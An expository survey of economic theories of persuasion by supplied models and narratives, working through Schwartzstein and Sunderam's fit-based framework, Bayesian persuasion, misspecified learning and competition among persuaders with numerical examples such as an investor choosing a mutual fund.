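# Persuasion by Supplied Models and Competing Narratives, and the Exploitation of Learners Who Hold Wrong Models

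## How does persuading with a model differ from persuading with information?

Model persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe by offering them a way to interpret facts they already have, without adding or hiding evidence. In this literature, a *model* is a rule that gives the probability of every possible set of data in every possible state of the world, and the *receiver* is whoever interprets the data and then acts. Most of the formal work dates from about 2019 onward. A related, older line of research studies *misspecified* models, which leave out the process that generates the data. Both lines of research apply to people and to learning algorithms, since either can interpret good data with a bad model, and someone else can gain when they do.

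The 1988 race for the Republican presidential nomination gives a clear example of the method. In February, Vice President George H. W. Bush lost the Iowa caucuses, an early contest, to Senator Bob Dole. Before New Hampshire voted a week later, Judd Gregg, a congressman who co-chaired Bush's campaign there, said that his state "picks presidents and it's fairly obvious Iowa picks corn", according to a newspaper quotation in Barry Popik's *Iowa*. The campaign had begun playing down Iowa before the caucuses. *Iowa, Which Gave Him Warm Welcome in '80, May Give Him Cold Shoulder* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported two weeks ahead of them that Bush, then 10 or 15 points behind, was reminding audiences in other states that Ronald Reagan had lost Iowa too. Bush himself had won Iowa in 1980, and he still credited that win with making him vice president.

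Gregg's line offered donors and voters a view of how caucus results relate to presidential prospects. It gave them no new fact about Bush, and they already knew the Iowa result. A donor who takes Iowa seriously thinks that strong candidates seldom lose there, while one who accepts Gregg's line thinks that strong and weak candidates lose there about equally often, so the loss is no guide to Bush's strength. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), one of the two main formal theories in the field, opens with a version of the same saying.

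### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, makes the difference precise. In this rule, the *prior* is the belief before the evidence arrives, the *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence in each possible state of the world, and the *posterior* is the belief afterwards.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate them with an investor, Pat, who is considering an actively managed fund. A good fund will do better than a cheap index fund and a bad one will do worse. Pat's prior is that 20% of funds are good. He thinks that a good fund has a 75% chance of a high return in a given year and a bad fund a 25% chance. This fund had a high return last year. Out of 100 funds, then, Pat expects 15 good ones and 20 bad ones with high returns, and the rule gives

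P(good | high) = P(high | good) × P(good) / P(high) = (0.75 × 0.20) / 0.35 ≈ 43%.

Pat invests only at 50% or more, so he stays out.

A persuader can change Pat's posterior by changing only the likelihoods, leaving the fund's record and his prior as they are. If a sceptic convinces him, as in the corn argument, that high returns are luck and equally common among good and bad funds, his posterior goes back to 20%. Suppose instead that a broker who wants the sale convinces him that every good fund has a high year but only one bad fund in five does. Out of 100 funds, 20 good ones and 16 bad ones would then have this record, so his posterior is 56% and he invests.

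The broker cannot assert that good funds are more common than Pat thinks. Schwartzstein and Sunderam need this restriction because a persuader who could propose both the prior and the likelihoods could make a receiver who was willing to listen believe anything. They also assume that Pat drops his *default model*, the reading he would use if nobody proposed another, only for one that makes the known data at least as probable. The broker's story just meets this condition, since the data have a probability of 36% under his story and 35% under Pat's default model.

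### Three ways to persuade with information

Older theories of persuasion hold the receiver's model fixed and vary what the receiver learns. Barron and Fries note in *Narrative Persuasion* (2024) that economists in this tradition explain persuasion by superior knowledge, with people listening because the speaker may know something they don't. But Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, starts from a speaker who always wants the same action and can say anything without penalty. A rational receiver would ignore this speaker because he would always say whatever works. Each of the older theories avoids this problem by changing something about the speaker's situation.

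In theories of disclosure, the speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie, because the listener can check what he shows. The furnace salesman in Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) persuades this way when he displays a chart of one furnace's lower lifetime cost. But buyers can also draw conclusions from silence. Little supposes that a product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that sellers reveal it only when it is above one half. Buyers who hear nothing then infer an average quality of one quarter. A seller with quality 0.4 would rather prove it than be taken for 0.25, so sellers like him reveal their quality too, and the average among those still silent falls again. The argument repeats until every seller has revealed his quality. It requires buyers who know that the seller has the evidence and who draw the right conclusion when he withholds it.

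Cheap talk is the opposite case, in which the expert can freely send any message and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an expert whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still tell her, in effect, which interval the truth lies in. Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and the expert always wants the listener's action to be 0.1 higher than would be best for her. By the formula in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), a set of MIT course notes, the most he can credibly tell her is whether the number is above or below 0.3. She then chooses 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it is below. An expert who knows that the number is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the number is lower he prefers 0.15, and if it is higher he prefers 0.65, so he reports truthfully.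 If the gap between the action he wants and the one best for her is 0.25 or more, he can convey nothing.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) instead let the speaker design the inquiry. A prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must by law report the outcome in full. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if that chance reaches 50%. With no investigation she always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It then points to guilt in 60% of cases (the 30% who are guilty and another 30% who are not). The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she still convicts in all of these cases because the chance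 of guilt is exactly 50%.

However, the prosecutor can't change the judge's belief on average. In 60% of cases she ends up with a 50% belief in guilt, and in the other 40% she is certain of innocence. The average is 30%, where she started. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors with this property "Bayes plausible", and they prove that this is the only restriction on the prosecutor when the judge is rational. He can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior by choosing the right investigation. Little explains that a receiver who expected a message to raise her belief on average should have raised it already.

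Model persuasion is not bound by this limit. Suppose Pat's default model is also the true one, so that 35% of funds have a high year. After a high year, the broker tells the story that raises Pat's belief that the fund is good to 56%. After a low year, he says that low returns are mostly bad luck and happen to 70% of funds, good and bad alike. Pat's own model gives a low year a probability of only 65%, so he accepts the broker's account as the better fit and stays at 20%, when his own model would have lowered his belief to 8%. Averaged over high and low years, Pat's belief that the fund is good rises from 20% to 32%, even though he has seen only returns that he could already interpret with his own model.

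A *sophisticated* receiver, who allows for the broker having a story ready for either outcome, could correct for some of this. In their basic model, Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume a *naive* receiver, who does not. They defend the assumption by citing evidence that people underreact to their advisers' incentives, and by noting that even social scientists struggle to discount hypotheses chosen after seeing the data. They also report that their main results hold qualitatively when receivers are more sceptical of biased persuaders. Supplied models can also help. A patient who has no idea how to interpret a test result is usually better off with the doctor's reading than with none.

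### Why more data need not cure a wrong model

Whether a longer record would correct Pat depends on which possibilities he can consider. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give the example of a fair coin and a learner who believes that its chance of heads is 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. These options exclude the true value, 0.5. The learner applies Bayes' rule correctly and, in the long run, becomes certain that the chance is 0.6.

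After 100 flips with 50 heads, the value 0.6 makes the sequence about 800 times as probable as 0.3 does, and the other two values fit even worse. Another 100 such flips multiply the ratio by about 800 again. So more data make the learner surer of 0.6, which is false but fits best among the values the learner can consider. The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. He also found an exception. If the only candidates are 0.25 and 0.75, which fit a fair coin equally well, the learner's beliefs never settle and keep swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

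Unlike coin flips, sales figures and election results often depend on what the learner does. Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016) extends the idea to such cases. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each person takes the best action given their belief, and that belief fits the data generated by these actions at least as well as any other they consider possible. A person's own actions can therefore produce the evidence that sustains their wrong belief indefinitely.

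Esponda and Pouzo's learners never notice that 0.6 is wrong, even after seeing half of a thousand flips come up heads, because the theory assumes that they don't question the list itself. That assumption seems reasonable for a bias people don't know they have. It is harder to accept for somebody who knows that their model is a simplification, and Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge that work on how such people choose and revise their models is still at an early stage.

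### Narratives and causal graphs

Many of the wrong models that matter in practice are causal stories, which economists usually call "narratives", though they disagree on what the word means. Roos and Reccius (2021), in *Narratives in economics*, found 327 papers listed under economics with the word in their titles, but no common definition. Some authors meant a story and others little more than a topic. Robert Shiller, who popularised the term, describes narratives as stories about economic events that spread from person to person like a disease. *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2022) defines a narrative as the set of causes to which people attribute an outcome, which may be a policy, the power of some social group, or neither. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025) looks for statements of the form "A causes B". Barron and Fries also count Schwartzstein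 and Sunderam's likelihood functions as narratives, and propose "a causal explanation that makes sense of a collection of events" as common ground.

From here on, *model* still means a likelihood function, and *narrative* means an interpretation that links events. In the other main formal account, Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler use *narrative* more narrowly to mean a causal graph together with a choice of which variables to put in it. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) also use causal graphs in their empirical work. They asked more than 10,000 American households to explain a surge in inflation in their own words, and drew the answers as graphs.

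A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) explains that an arrow from one variable to another means that intervening on the first may change the second when everything else is held fixed. The arrows cannot form a loop. When two variables affect each other, as income and spending do, the graph includes a separate variable for each at each date, so that this month's income affects next month's spending, which affects later income. The graph shows which variables affect which others, but not how strongly. Combined with the frequencies in the data, it gives a prediction for each action.

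Two small graphs recur in this literature. Roos and Reccius illustrate Eliaz and Spiegler's idea with an arrow from trade policy to imports from China and another from imports to employment. This is a *lever narrative*, which experimenters call a chain: the action changes a third variable, which changes the outcome. In the other graph, the action and an outside variable each have an arrow into the outcome, and neither affects the other. For example, trade policy and the state of the world economy affect employment separately. Barron and Fries call this a *threat narrative*, and experimenters call it a collider. It is also called an *opportunity narrative*, the name used in later sections. Two people can accept the same figures for all the variables and still disagree about what a tariff would do, because one has the first graph in mind and the other has the second.

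A model can also reverse cause and effect. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a voter who sees interest rates and prices rising together and blames the central bank for the inflation it is trying to fight. The correlation is real, but the voter thinks higher rates pushed prices up, when the bank raised rates because prices were rising.

### Supplying a wrong model and profiting from one

In another of their examples, a firm advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign for holiday sales that might have happened anyway. An advertising agency could profit from this mistake in two different ways.

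The agency could persuade the firm that advertising raises sales. *Supplying a wrong model* means getting the receiver to adopt it, so the model has to pass whatever test the receiver applies. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) studies an extreme case in which the receiver starts with no model and the persuader, who knows the true one, proposes a causal graph that may leave variables out. A naive receiver accepts any graph consistent with the data on the variables it includes, while a sophisticated one accepts the claimed cause only if the data rule out every alternative, including reverse causation. The agency could more easily persuade a firm that checked only whether sales rise when advertising does.

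The agency could instead find a firm that already believes in its December campaigns. *Profiting from a model the learner already holds* requires no story. The agency has to know or guess what the firm believes, then set a price that looks fair under that belief. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that most earlier work on misspecified learning takes people's models as given in this way and does not ask who promoted them. A firm that has learned to distrust agencies' explanations may turn away an agency that offers a story, but it will still overpay one that exploits its existing belief without explaining anything.

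## How can a wrong model beat the true one?

A wrong model can beat the true one because a persuader who speaks after the events can choose a model to fit what happened, while the true model must also allow for everything else that might have happened. Schwartzstein and Sunderam built their theory around this advantage in a 2021 article in the *American Economic Review*. In their theory, the receiver checks every model against the data, and a false model can pass that check more easily than the true one.

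The persuader and the receiver share a prior over the possible states of the world, and they see the same data. The receiver has a default model. The persuader, having seen the data, proposes another, and the receiver compares the two by their *fit*, the probability that a model gives to the observed data, averaged over his prior:

Fit = sum over all states of (prior probability of the state × probability of the data in that state).

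The receiver adopts the proposed model if it fits at least as well as the default, and then takes the action that looks best to him. Among the models the receiver would adopt, the persuader proposes the one that leads to the most profitable action for the persuader.

Some receivers, like a patient who can't read a test result, have no useful default model and accept any proposal. The persuader's job looks much harder when the receiver's default is the true model, perhaps because a watchdog or an academic has explained it to him. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's leading example is this harder case.

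### Two failures, then three successes

An investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth startup. Her first two failed and the next three succeeded. She has some success rate θ between 0 and 1, and the investor initially considers every value equally likely. The true model, which is also the investor's default, is that the same rate applied to all five startups.

For a given θ, the probability of this exact record is (1−θ)²θ³. Averaged over all values of θ, it is

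∫(1−θ)²θ³ dθ = 1/60 ≈ 1.7%.

With this prior, the forecast after S successes in K attempts is (S+1)/(K+2). Three successes in five attempts therefore give 4/7, or 57%.

A persuader who wants the investment now says that this time is different. After the second failure, the story goes, the entrepreneur began afresh with a new success rate, again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first two startups then reveal nothing about the sixth. The fit of this story is

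∫(1−θ)² dθ × ∫θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 ≈ 8.3%,

and the forecast, from three successes in three attempts, is 4/5, or 80%. The false story makes the record five times as probable as the true model does, so the investor adopts it.

The persuader could have put the break elsewhere. Working through every position gives these results:

| Story | Fit | Forecast for the next startup |
|---|---|---|
| No break (the true model) | 1/60 | 57% |
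| Break after the first startup | 1/40 | 67% |
| Break after the second | 1/12 | 80% |
| Break after the third | 1/36 | 75% |
| Break after the fourth | 1/60 | 67% |

All four false stories pass. The last only ties, but the theory settles ties in the persuader's favour. The most flattering story also happens to fit best.

Adding an extra success rate to a story doesn't always make it fit better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an entrepreneur who has failed twice. That record has a probability of 1/3 under a single success rate, but only 1/4 under a separate rate for each startup. Letting the rate change improves the fit when the record looks as if something changed, and a persuader who has already seen the record knows whether it does.

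So far the investor has considered only breaks. Suppose instead that he would consider any model, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call being *maximally open to persuasion*. The persuader could then say that this exact record is certain for entrepreneurs in the top sixtieth of success rates and impossible for everyone else. The record has a probability of 1/60 under this story, the same as under the true model, so the investor accepts it. He now places the entrepreneur's rate between 59/60 and 1 and forecasts a 99% chance of success. Hardly any real investor would accept this story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam agree that the assumption is unrealistic, but they use it to find out how much the data alone constrain a persuader.

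### Too good to be true

The data limit the persuader somewhat, as the case of Pat and the mutual fund shows. Pat's prior was 20%. Under his default model, a high year had a probability of 35%, and seeing one raised his confidence to 43%, short of the 50% he needs to invest.

Pat rejects the broker's most tempting claim as too good to be true. The claim is that a high return proves the fund is good, because good funds always have high years and bad funds never do. But only 20% of funds are good, so under this claim a high year would have a probability of just 20%, which is lower than the probability Pat's own model gives it.

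To match Pat's 35%, the broker has to concede that some bad funds have high years too. If all good funds have high years, at least 18.75% of bad funds must as well, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.1875 = 0.35. At exactly that share, Pat's confidence that the fund is good is 0.20/0.35, or 57%, which is the highest that any story matching his 35% can produce.

If Pat were more pessimistic and thought that only 10% of funds were good, his default model would give a high year a probability of 30%. A story that gave it the same probability could make him at most 33% confident that the fund is good (0.10/0.30). A story that made him 50% confident could give a high year a probability of at most 20%, so it would fit worse than his default model and fail to persuade him.

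The broker can persuade Pat more easily when the return is very unusual. Suppose Pat thinks that very high returns are rarer than high ones but no more informative, and that 15% of good funds and 5% of bad ones have them. Under his default model, the probability of a very high return is then only 7%. Under the broker's claim that all good funds and no bad ones have such returns, it is 20%. Pat therefore accepts the claim he rejected before and becomes certain that the fund is good.

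### The trade-off between fit and movement

These limits all come from one piece of algebra. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in a state equals the prior times the probability of the data in that state, divided by the fit. Rearranged, this is

probability of the data in a state = (new belief / prior) × fit.

A probability cannot exceed 1. So, for every state, the fit can be no larger than the prior divided by the new belief. The tightest limit comes from the state whose probability grows by the largest factor, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam call that factor the *movement*. A persuader can reach the limit exactly, by making the data certain in that state and proportionally less likely in the others. Hence

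maximum fit = 1 / movement.

A story that makes the data certain fits perfectly but changes no one's beliefs, because people learn nothing from data that were bound to occur. A story that changes beliefs a lot must make the data unlikely, so it fits poorly. Raising Pat's belief from 20% to 50% multiplies it by 2.5, which limits the story's fit to 1/2.5, or 40%. The broker can persuade Pat because this limit is above the 35% fit of Pat's default model.

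Since the proposal must fit at least as well as the default, the persuader can produce a set of beliefs only if, for every state,

new belief ≤ prior / fit of the default model.

When the receiver is open to any model, the persuader can also produce any set of beliefs within these limits. To do so, the persuader can set the probability of the data in each state to (new belief / prior) × the default's fit. None of these probabilities exceeds 1, and the resulting model fits exactly as well as the default.

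The rule favours conclusions that people already find likely. Pat starts out 80% sure that the fund is bad, so becoming certain that it is bad would be a movement of only 1.25, while becoming certain that it is good would be a movement of 5. Competition between persuaders also favours stories that fit well and move beliefs little. Exchanging interpretations with friends or colleagues can have a similar effect. In *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt whichever interpretation in their network best explains the data, and find that for many network structures the exchange leaves beliefs closer to the priors than they were before.

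The ceiling also differs from one receiver to the next, which makes private messages valuable. Schwartzstein and Sunderam add a second investor, Oscar, who thinks that 40% of funds are good and that any fund, good or bad, has a 64% chance of a high year. The broker could persuade either man alone. But Oscar's default model fits so well that the most favourable story he will accept is one in which 40% of bad funds have high years. Pat accepts this story too, since it gives a high year a probability of 52%, but it leaves him only 38% confident that the fund is good. If Pat's prior were 25%, the public message would backfire, because he would have invested under his own model but would not after hearing it.

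### Why more data can help the persuader

The default's fit is the denominator of the bound, so persuasion gets easier as the data become harder to explain. Nobody could persuade American drivers that a red light means go, because the usual explanation fits what they see almost perfectly. It is easier to persuade people about share prices, because even a correct account of a market leaves most daily movements to chance and gives any particular run of them a tiny probability.

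A longer record makes this worse. Suppose that Pat's fund follows its high year with a low one, and that Pat treats the two years as independent given the fund's quality. Under his default model the two years cancel out, because good and bad funds both produce a high year and then a low one with a probability of 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75%. His belief that the fund is good therefore returns to 20%. After the high year alone, the broker could raise that belief to no more than 57%. Now the broker can make Pat certain that the fund is good by saying that good funds always have a high year followed by a low one and bad funds never do. Under the broker's model the record has a probability of 20%, just above the 18.75% under Pat's.

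This trick needs a receiver who will consider any story. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam therefore simulated a more ordinary receiver, who accepts only claims that some number of the most recent flips of a coin are the relevant ones. They drew 5,000 sequences of 100 flips for each of 40 different coins. A persuader who wanted the chance of heads to look high chose how many recent flips to count, provided the resulting model fit the data better than the true one. Knowing the true model protected receivers when heads were rare, but helped them little when the chance of heads was around one half or higher. The average exaggeration grew with the length of the sequence, since a longer history contains more places to start counting.

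That result depends on the persuader having more stories to choose from as the data grow. If the persuader can discard only the first one, two or three flips, the effect fades as the sequence gets longer. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find this restriction less plausible than their own assumption, though it would describe a receiver who insists on seeing nearly the whole record.

Data that the receiver will read in only one way have the opposite effect. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call such data unambiguous, and call data that are open to interpretation ambiguous. Unambiguous data in effect reset the prior before the persuader starts. If Pat learns something about the fund that no broker can explain away, and it cuts his confidence to 2%, the ceiling after one high year and one low year is 0.02/0.1875, or about 11%, where before there was none. But each further pair of high and low years multiplies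 the default's fit by 0.1875 again, so a second pair raises the ceiling to 57% and a third removes it.

In general, enough unambiguous data will defeat any particular false belief if the amount of ambiguous data stays the same. A persuader can induce any belief if there is enough ambiguous data, except belief in states that the unambiguous data have ruled out entirely. For example, a presidential candidate and her opponents can reinterpret much of her long public career, but no interpretation can make a 29-year-old eligible, because the American constitution sets a minimum age of 35.

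A persuader who could choose what to publish would exploit this. Schwartzstein and Sunderam extend their model to a persuader who must reveal whatever evidence he gathers but may interpret it afterwards. They find that a risk-averse persuader wants as much ambiguous, completely uninformative evidence as possible. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, by contrast, needs an investigation that is at least partly informative, because the judge knows how to interpret it. Jain, an economist at HEC Paris, finds that full disclosure can backfire even for a benevolent sender when the audience may misinterpret the information.

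### Share charts and a business bestseller

Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the fit rule to two popular stories. One is technical analysis, the practice of predicting share prices from patterns in past prices. In a common version, a share's price tends to rise from a low "support" price and fall from a high "resistance" price. The default model is a random walk, in which the price is equally likely to rise or fall each day. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's version of technical analysis, the chance of a rise is 75% once the price has touched the support, 25% once it has touched the resistance, and 50% before it has touched either.

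If a price rises from 3 to a resistance at 4, falls twice to a support at 2, and rises again, the random walk gives these four moves a probability of 0.5⁴, about 6%. The chart story gives them 0.5 × 0.75³, about 21%. With the support and resistance levels that one advisory firm drew, the chart story fits Amazon's share price from 8 to 28 January 2019 more than four times as well as the random walk does. The analyst chose both the levels and the period after seeing the prices. Another analyst used a different pattern for the same month and recommended betting against the share.

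The other story is Jim Collins's *Good to Great* (2001), a management book about 11 companies that, according to Collins, leapt from good results to great ones. He picked the companies because they had beaten the market for 15 years after the leap, and then looked for what they had in common. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare the claim that the companies' expected return changed once, at the leap, with the claim that it never changed. The average yearly return was about 6% before the leap and 23% in the 15 years after, and on the book's own data the first claim fits over eight times as well as the second. In the roughly 20 years that followed, the average return fell to about 5%. With those years included, the first claim fits 23% worse than the second.

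The book was still among the five bestselling business books of 2016–17. Collins replied to his critics that good habits remain good even if a company later drops them, and he went on to publish *How the Mighty Fall*. Schwartzstein and Sunderam ask whether having to stand by an earlier story would restrain a persuader like this. It may not if the receiver insists only on consistency. A persuader with foresight can say that the early data were inevitable and that it is too soon to learn anything from them. This story fits the early data perfectly and leaves the persuader free to tell any story later. An earlier story can handicap the persuader if it has changed the prior that the receiver brings to new data. In their startup example, the persuader then does worse on average than by speaking only once.

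Both applications show that a popular story fits its data better than a sensible default does. They can't show whether readers and investors believed the stories because of that better fit, a question economists have since studied in laboratory experiments.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The fit rule matters less than one might expect. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2022) instead assumes that the receiver accepts any model that gets the overall frequency of each piece of news right. Pat would then insist that 35% of funds have high years, but would not favor a model that fit better. When the persuader speaks after the news, the ceiling is again the prior divided by the probability of the news, or 57% for Pat, because the broker only ever needed to match the default model's fit. The ceiling does depend on the broker speaking last. Ispano finds that a persuader who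 has to commit to a story before the news arrives can produce fewer beliefs.

A more serious objection is that people find some stories implausible before they look at any data. The theory leaves this out, because its receiver has a prior over states of the world but none over models, and judges each model by fit alone. Schwartzstein and Sunderam reply that receivers need experts because they can't come up with the models themselves, so they could hardly have weighed those models in advance. They also suggest extending the theory so that the receiver attaches a weight to each model on hearing it, perhaps penalising complicated ones. In the startup example, the investor would then keep the true model if it seemed more than five times as plausible as a model with a break after the second failure.

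An investor who had thought of every possible break beforehand would still move toward the persuader's forecast. Suppose he gave a probability of one half to no break and divided the other half equally among the four possible breaks. Using the fits and forecasts in the table, he would estimate the next startup's chance of success at about 70%. So roughly half of the persuader's gain, from 57% to 80%, is what an open-minded person would conclude from a record that does look like a change, and the rest comes from the investor's failure to ask how many other stories were available.

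This last investor averages over models, whereas Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver adopts the one that fits best and ignores the rest. They defend that choice by citing psychological evidence that people think in categories. They also work out what happens if the receiver weights the default and the proposal by their fit. Averaging in this way helps people whose own model fits badly but harms those whose model fits well. For example, Pat would give some weight even to the story that a high return proves the fund is good. Its fit is 20% against the default's 35%, so it gets a weight of 36%. Combined with the 43% from his own model, that makes him 64% confident that the fund is good, which is more than any story could achieve when he chose between models. After a very high return, averaging leaves him 85% confident, whereas choosing would have made him certain.

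Pat also ignores the broker's commission. Schwartzstein and Sunderam relax this assumption by letting the receiver mark down the fit of any self-serving model by some percentage, which lowers the ceiling on beliefs by the same percentage. How much this helps depends on the case. A discount of more than 12.5% would keep Pat out of the fund, but the entrepreneur's story of a fresh start would still work with a discount of up to 80%. If the investor were open to any model, the persuader could raise the forecast to 92% even with a discount of 90%. A very sceptical receiver, however, also turns down accurate models that happen to suit the person proposing them.

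Bauch and Foerster (2024), in *Strategic communication of narratives*, study a receiver whose suspicion is more refined than a flat discount. He knows exactly what the sender wants and works out which stories she would tell in which circumstances. As in Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk, the sender can then convey only which group of models contains the true one. If the receiver chooses the best-fitting model in that group, the sender does worse than she would against a naive receiver, whichever model is true. The receiver sometimes does worse than a naive one too, because his suspicion can prevent the sender from passing on an interpretation that would have helped them both. He also needs to know more than Pat does. He has in mind a complete list of possible models that includes the true one, while Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver knows only his default and whatever others propose.

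The extreme results depend most on the assumption that people are open to any model. If Pat judged models by fit alone, someone who wanted him out of the fund could persuade him that a high return proves it is bad. If bad funds always had high years and good ones never did, a high year would have a probability of 80%, compared with 35% under Pat's own model. Pat would reject this model because he knows that good funds do better than bad ones. Schwartzstein and Sunderam accept that this knowledge would restrain a persuader, as would a demand for internal consistency, for example the view that if drinking could give someone a heart attack at 45, it can't be good for them at 47. They leave the analysis of these restrictions to later work. Until someone specifies which models a given audience would refuse to consider, the bound gives the most that a persuader could achieve with that audience,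 and the actual figure may be far lower.

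## Does competition among persuaders bring the audience closer to the truth?

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, competition tends to return people to what they believed before they saw the data. This protects them from being misled by a single persuader, but it also stops them from learning from data that should have changed their minds.

So far, the broker has had to beat only Pat's default model. Now suppose a rival who sells index funds also offers Pat a model to explain the fund's high year, and Pat adopts whichever of the three models fits best. Suppose too that Pat is deciding how much to invest in the fund, so the broker gains whenever Pat's confidence in it rises and the rival gains whenever it falls.

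Whatever the broker proposes, the rival can say that high returns always happen, in both good and bad funds. Under this claim, the high year had a probability of 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 1 = 100%, so no story can fit better. Pat's confidence stays at his prior of 20%, because the claim makes high returns equally likely in good and bad funds. The broker's most favourable story would have raised his confidence to 57%, but its fit is only 35%.

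The rival would prefer to persuade Pat that a high year proves the fund is bad. This claim has a fit of 80%, so it too would beat the broker's story. But then the broker could say that high returns always happen, and bring Pat's belief that the fund is good back up to 20%.

### Which beliefs survive

Schwartzstein and Sunderam look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of proposals that no persuader wants to change given what the others propose. If the receiver is open to any model, a belief can survive in equilibrium under two conditions. First, some model that leads to the belief must fit at least as well as the default. Second, there must be no other belief that a persuader prefers and that can be made to fit better.

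Because of the trade-off between fit and movement, a story that leaves Pat 30% confident in the fund can have a fit of at most 67%. The rival prefers 20% and can offer a story that leaves him there with a fit of 100%, so Pat doesn't end up at 30%. A story that leaves him 10% confident can have a fit of at most 89%, and the broker, who prefers 20% to 10%, can counter it with the same 100% story. The same argument rules out every belief except the prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that this happens whenever at least one persuader gains from higher expectations and at least one from lower ones. In their startup example, two opposed persuaders bring the investor's forecast back to 50%, as if the entrepreneur had no record.

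Whether this is an improvement depends on how far the truth lies from the prior. The correct forecast for the startup is 57%, and a lone persuader could have raised the audience's forecast to 99%, so competition helps a lot. If Pat's default model is true, his confidence in the fund should be 43%. Competition leaves him 23 points too low, a larger error than the 14 points too high he would be with a lone broker.

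Three further results describe what happens as the number of persuaders grows:

- With two or more persuaders, the prior is always an equilibrium belief, whatever they want. Even two brokers who both want Pat to invest could get stuck there, because if both say that high returns always happen, neither can gain by changing his story alone. Schwartzstein and Sunderam don't think this is always the most natural outcome, and they expect persuaders with identical interests to succeed in moving beliefs.
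- If the prior is the only equilibrium belief, it remains the only one when more persuaders join.
- The correct belief may be an equilibrium and then stop being one when more persuaders join. For example, two honest advisers who care only that Pat ends up at 43% can keep him there, but not once the index-fund seller starts talking to him.

All this assumes that the receiver is open to any model. If the startup investor considers only stories with a single break in the record, the most flattering story also fits best. No opponent can then offer a story that fits better, so the forecast stays at 80%. In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples with a limited set of models, competition moves beliefs only part of the way towards the prior.

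Competition can even cause overreaction when some of the data have only one possible reading. Suppose a company reports poor earnings, which nobody can explain away. Its recent share price is good news but open to interpretation. Competing persuaders neutralise the good news, so investors react too strongly to the bad news.

### Why competing evidence is different

Competition often works better when the persuaders supply evidence. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge only just willing to convict 60% of them all. If a defence lawyer could order tests too, a little added doubt would get most of those 60% acquitted, so the prosecutor would want stronger evidence. Once either side orders a conclusive test, the other can't undo it, and the judge convicts all of the guilty 30% and nobody else. *Competing Persuaders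 in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that when the persuaders' interests are directly opposed, there is always an equilibrium in which they reveal everything. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, also finds that competition can force persuaders to be fully informative when the audience chooses just one of them to deal with.

No opponent can undo the conclusive test or the claim that high returns always happen, but the two have opposite effects because the theories make different assumptions about the receiver. The judge knows how each test works, so she learns the truth from a conclusive result. Pat does not know how returns come about and chooses between explanations by how well they fit, so he accepts the explanation nobody can beat and learns nothing from it.

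Even with evidence, competition doesn't always help. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that its effect on how much senders reveal is ambiguous in general. They identify a condition on the signals available to each sender under which competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever they want. Other researchers have found settings where competition reduces disclosure.

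### When an honest adviser should use a false model

Suppose an adviser wants Pat to hold the correct belief, 43%, and the broker is his only competitor. If the adviser explains the true model, which has a fit of 35%, the broker can still raise Pat's confidence to 57%.

The adviser does better by saying that every good fund has a high year and so does one bad fund in three. The true figures are 75% and 25%, but the false ones have the same three-to-one ratio, so they lead Pat to the same belief. The story's fit is 0.20 + 0.80 × 1/3, or 47%. No story that fits as well can make Pat more than 43% confident, so the broker can no longer mislead him.

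In the startup example, Schwartzstein and Sunderam find a false model that leads to the correct beliefs about the entrepreneur and fits her record 29 times as well as the true model. If an adviser proposes this false model, an optimistic persuader can raise the forecast to only 76%, instead of 99%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that a climate scientist may be at a disadvantage if she feels obliged to mention that some short-term variation in temperature is probably noise. If the data are pure noise, an expert who wants people to ignore them would persuade more people by saying that the results were inevitable than by calling them noise.

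This tactic has drawbacks that the one-off example doesn't show. The adviser fitted his model to a high year. If Pat later uses it to interpret a low year, Pat will be certain that the fund is bad, although under the true model it has an 8% chance of being good. The tactic also fails against the index-fund seller, because the seller's claim fits even better.

### One public message for two investors

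A persuader who has to tell everyone the same story may fail to persuade people he could have persuaded privately. The broker could persuade both Pat and Oscar in private, but no single public story gets both to invest. Oscar, as before, accepts a story only if at least 40% of bad funds have high years, while Pat invests only if at most 25% of them do. At 25%, Pat expects 20 good funds and 20 bad ones with high years out of every 100 funds, so he is exactly 50% confident that the fund is good, the minimum he needs to invest.

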